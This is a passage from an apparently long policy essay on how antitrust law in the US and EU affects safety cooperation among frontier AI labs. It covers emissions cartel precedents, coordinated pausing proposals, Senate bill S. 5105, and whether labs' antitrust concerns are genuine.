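The European Union leaves somewhat more room for a safety defense. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. But it exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to and leaves real competition in place. The labs could therefore offer evidence that a delay had made their products safer, which an American judge might refuse to weigh. They would have to prove all four points, and if they failed, the European Commission could fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales.

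### Carmakers and cleaner exhaust

Competitors can also agree to make their products less safe. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce air pollution from cars. The companies had described their work as a joint effort against smog, in which they pooled research and shared patents without charge. The government alleged that since 1953 they had used this arrangement to delay the devices by agreeing that none of them would install one before the others.

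California's experience supported the allegation. In 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, the carmakers fitted their own controls to the 1966 models. They settled the case in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted nothing, but promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and to let others use the patents for free.

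The alleged agreement made commercial sense. Few buyers would pay extra for cleaner air, and the first company to install a device would have shown regulators that the technology worked, making stricter rules likely for every company. Frontier labs could have the same reason to hold back a safeguard. If one lab shows that continuous monitoring of its AI agents is affordable, governments can require it of the rest.

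The European Commission punished a similar agreement in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings on cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a fluid that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A car with a bigger tank can use more of the fluid and clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but the tank takes up space. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required.

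The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because it had never before found a cartel based only on limits to technical development. It also told the companies that some of their cooperation raised no concern, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tanks. The same meetings had therefore produced both lawful standards and an unlawful limit on quality.

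In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached a deal with California to keep cutting emissions faster than the federal government planned to require. The Justice Department soon began investigating whether the four had illegally agreed with one another, and closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a lawyer in its antitrust division, later testified to Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter.

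The AdBlue cartel set an upper limit on how clean a car could be, while the California deal set a minimum that any company could exceed. Each carmaker could also have made its own deal with the state without a promise from the other three. A pause in AI development sets both a minimum for safety and a maximum for output. The inquiry into the California deal set no legal precedent, but it gives a lab's lawyers reason to worry that officials who dislike a safety agreement could investigate it even if the case against it is weak.

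### Forms of cooperation, from least to most risky

The legal risk of cooperation rises as each lab gives up more control over what it sells. Felstead ranks the versions of a pause by risk, and the same principles suggest how to rank other kinds of cooperation.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Very low, because nobody has to agree to anything | Announcing future plans that invite rivals to follow |
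| Sharing threat information | Low | Including prices, customers or launch dates |
| Common testing standards | Low to moderate | Shutting out a rival, or agreeing not to exceed the standard |
| A shared auditor | Moderate to high | Making one lab pause because another failed a test |
| A binding pause | High | Having no larger joint project and no government order |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, using only models that were already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. They could also have wanted to keep those models secret for ordinary commercial reasons.

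The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel for sharing threat information. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any startup, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If a member warns that criminals have found a way around a type of safeguard, the warning helps every member protect its customers and reveals little about the sender's business plans. But if a lab warns that a flaw has delayed its next model, its competitors also learn when to expect that model.

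Common standards have a mixed history. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model building code. The companies, which said that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. It lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the companies could be held liable, partly because competitors with a financial stake had packed the vote. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be legally safer if people without a financial stake decided what its tests require, and if any lab could set stricter rules for itself.

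### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed proposal for a pause, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. The developer notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models.
4. The labs investigate the danger and look for a way to reduce it.
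5. They resume work once their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize a pause. Suppose one lab's model turns out to give real help with biological weapons. Under voluntary pausing, that lab pauses, and each of the others decides for itself whether to follow. They might face public pressure to do so, but they could carry on. Felstead sees little legal risk in this version because the labs have no agreement.

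In the second version, the labs sign an agreement that requires the others to stop. Felstead thinks a court could treat this as a bare restriction on output and condemn it per se. In the third, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He finds this more defensible, but points out that one lab's failure would still stop another's work. A court could compare the auditor to the cinema operator whose letter connected the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*.

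An auditor's contracts would be less legally risky if they made each lab pause only when its own model failed the audit. The pause would then depend on that lab's product, and the lab would have reason to accept it even if its rivals did not. But a lab with a safe model could use the delay to overtake the one that had paused, and a lab that expected this might never sign.

The fourth version is a legal requirement to pause. Companies that obey a law have not conspired, so Felstead considers this the cleanest solution. Companies can also lobby for such a law together. The Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from jointly lobbying for a law, even one that would restrict competition, under a rule that began with a 1961 case about railroads.

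### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

Alaga and Schuett's second version works only if the labs commit to stopping, notify one another, accept checks and face consequences if they cheat. Felstead observes that these same requirements would establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

A price-fixing cartel needs most of the same things as a safety agreement. Its members have to detect cheating and punish it, so antitrust investigators look for evidence of both. A duty to tell competitors about every halted training run would also give labs detailed knowledge of a rival's production. Kovacic and colleagues count such knowledge as a "super plus factor", meaning strong circumstantial evidence of collusion, if the rival had no reason to share it. The labs could answer that they shared it for safety, but they would then be admitting that they had an agreement and explaining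 its purpose.

Vague promises carry less legal risk but provide less restraint. An intermediate case is the pledge in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead explains that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help. Carrying out the whole pledge might therefore require an agreement to restrict output. The charter does not define when the condition applies, so nobody can say when OpenAI would have to act.

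### Guidance from the government

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors as outdated. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they described "safety zones" for agreements that were unlikely to harm competition. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into a replacement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as under way in July. Just Security reports that RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market groups were among those who asked the agencies to cover AI safety.

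New guidelines could state that the agencies will judge a pause after a failed safety test under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies that the federal government is unlikely to sue them, but the guidelines would not bind judges, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the suit that subscribers have already brought over the alleged slowdown.

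A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered flaw but might be quick enough for a standards body due to start in 2027. Most experts on the Chamber's panel opposed a formal exemption but wanted some guidance. Several suggested such letters, and one asked for "prompt" replies.

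The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output. It could therefore protect a shared testing program, but not a pause. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

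### Senate bill S. 5105

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) would go further. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It lists six kinds of risk, including AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, escapes human control or dangerously improves itself. The bill would let companies share information about these risks without breaking antitrust law. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce the listed risks and they notified the Justice Department beforehand.

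Ten days earlier, the two senators had submitted a narrower version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That version protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay (Congressional Record, 2026). S. 5105 also expressly protects the agreement to delay, which a binding pause would need.

To use the exemption, a company sued over a delay would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. That could be difficult for a lab that was losing billions of dollars a quarter and stood to save money if everyone slowed down. Even if saving money was not its purpose, plaintiffs would search its emails for signs that it was. Because the exemption is a defense that must be proved in the lawsuit, the lab might still face years of litigation before winning.

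The bill has several gaps. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but not wait for its approval. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The part on sharing information expressly rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets, but the part on delays does not, though companies would still have to meet the exclusive-purpose test there. The exemption would not protect companies from the European Commission.

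Google supports the bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) quoted a Google vice president who welcomed "clear rules of the road". *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), also lists Encode AI and the AI Policy Network as supporters. An article in Just Security makes a detailed case for the bill, but its two writers disclose that their institute advised the sponsors.

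### Waivers, states and mandates

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also made a broader request, approaching Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want protection from smaller rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

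Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson does not reflexively oppose cooperation, since he had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines. The two requests can be consistent, because a company might want a law in the long run and permission to coordinate until Congress passes one.

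A narrow waiver might not need a new law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and give the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The government would have to supervise the companies closely, and an administration that calls their request "moat-digging" seems unlikely to do so.

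*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state could act instead. Since a 1943 case about California raisin growers, the Supreme Court has allowed states to replace competition with regulation. The state must clearly adopt this as its policy and actively supervise the companies involved. It could not simply approve whatever pause the labs proposed and leave them to run it.

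A federal law requiring all frontier labs to pause at certain danger thresholds would remove the need for an agreement. California's law already does a little of this, because it requires each large developer to follow its own safety framework. If several labs independently promised to pause after failing the same test, the state could enforce each promise separately. But the fines are small for a frontier lab, and the labs have recently been weakening such promises.

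| Remedy | What it would protect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New federal guidelines | Cooperation the agencies approve of, but only from federal lawsuits | Under revision, with none reported |
| Business review letter | One specific plan, from a Justice Department challenge | Already available |
| S. 5105 and its House companion | Information sharing and some delays | Sent to committees in July, with no vote reported since |
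| Broad exemption or waiver | Possibly a general slowdown | The administration has criticized it |
| State supervision | Whatever the state authorizes and supervises | A proposal |
| Federal duty to pause | Pauses the law requires | No such law |

The Senate bill is before the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5105*. Its House companion, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has nine sponsors from both parties and went to the House Judiciary Committee. An exemption could also pass as part of the defense bill, which Congress was still debating in early December. Senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

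### Legal fear or a convenient excuse

A lab that doesn't want to cooperate can blame antitrust law, so the best test of whether the law is the real obstacle is cooperation that every lab should want. One example is stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed in 2026 that Chinese labs had been copying their models this way on a large scale. This hurts all three, so their rivalry gives them little reason not to cooperate against it.

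Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. He blamed antitrust concerns. His testimony is good evidence that fear of antitrust law prevents some useful cooperation, but it is not conclusive. The forum would benefit from a clearer law, and the labs may also have been reluctant to share information about their customers' accounts with competitors.

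Other evidence suggests that the labs can cooperate when they want to. By mid-September OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), although Congress had passed no antitrust exemption. The labs also have not done some things that antitrust law plainly allows. Without asking a rival, each could lengthen its own tests, publish more of the results or give outside evaluators permanent access. Where a lab has not taken such steps, its reasons must be cost, secrecy or competition. Even Just Security, which calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

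Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that the law should not prevent legitimate sharing, and 20 months later Congress passed an exemption. But removing the legal obstacle was not enough to make companies share with the government. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that few participants in the government's automated sharing system were contributing information of their own.

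The repeated game described earlier suggests which labs an exemption would affect. In its basic case, restraint earned each lab 10 per period and could last if the labs' discount factor was at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 6), or 0.56. Suppose that holding back under an agreement also costs each lab 2 per period in expected legal liability. Restraint then earns only 8, and the minimum discount factor rises to (15 − 8)/(15 − 6), or 0.78. An exemption would therefore make restraint possible for labs with discount factors between 0.56 and 0.78. More patient labs could already hold back despite the legal risk, and less patient ones would race with or without an exemption.

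A lab below 0.56 would still have a reason to blame the law in public, so its statements are weak evidence. A request for a business review letter on a detailed plan would be better evidence, because a company using the law as an excuse would risk being told it could go ahead. If S. 5105 passed, how labs used it would be better evidence still. But the bill would keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so outsiders might never learn whether any lab had used it to slow down.
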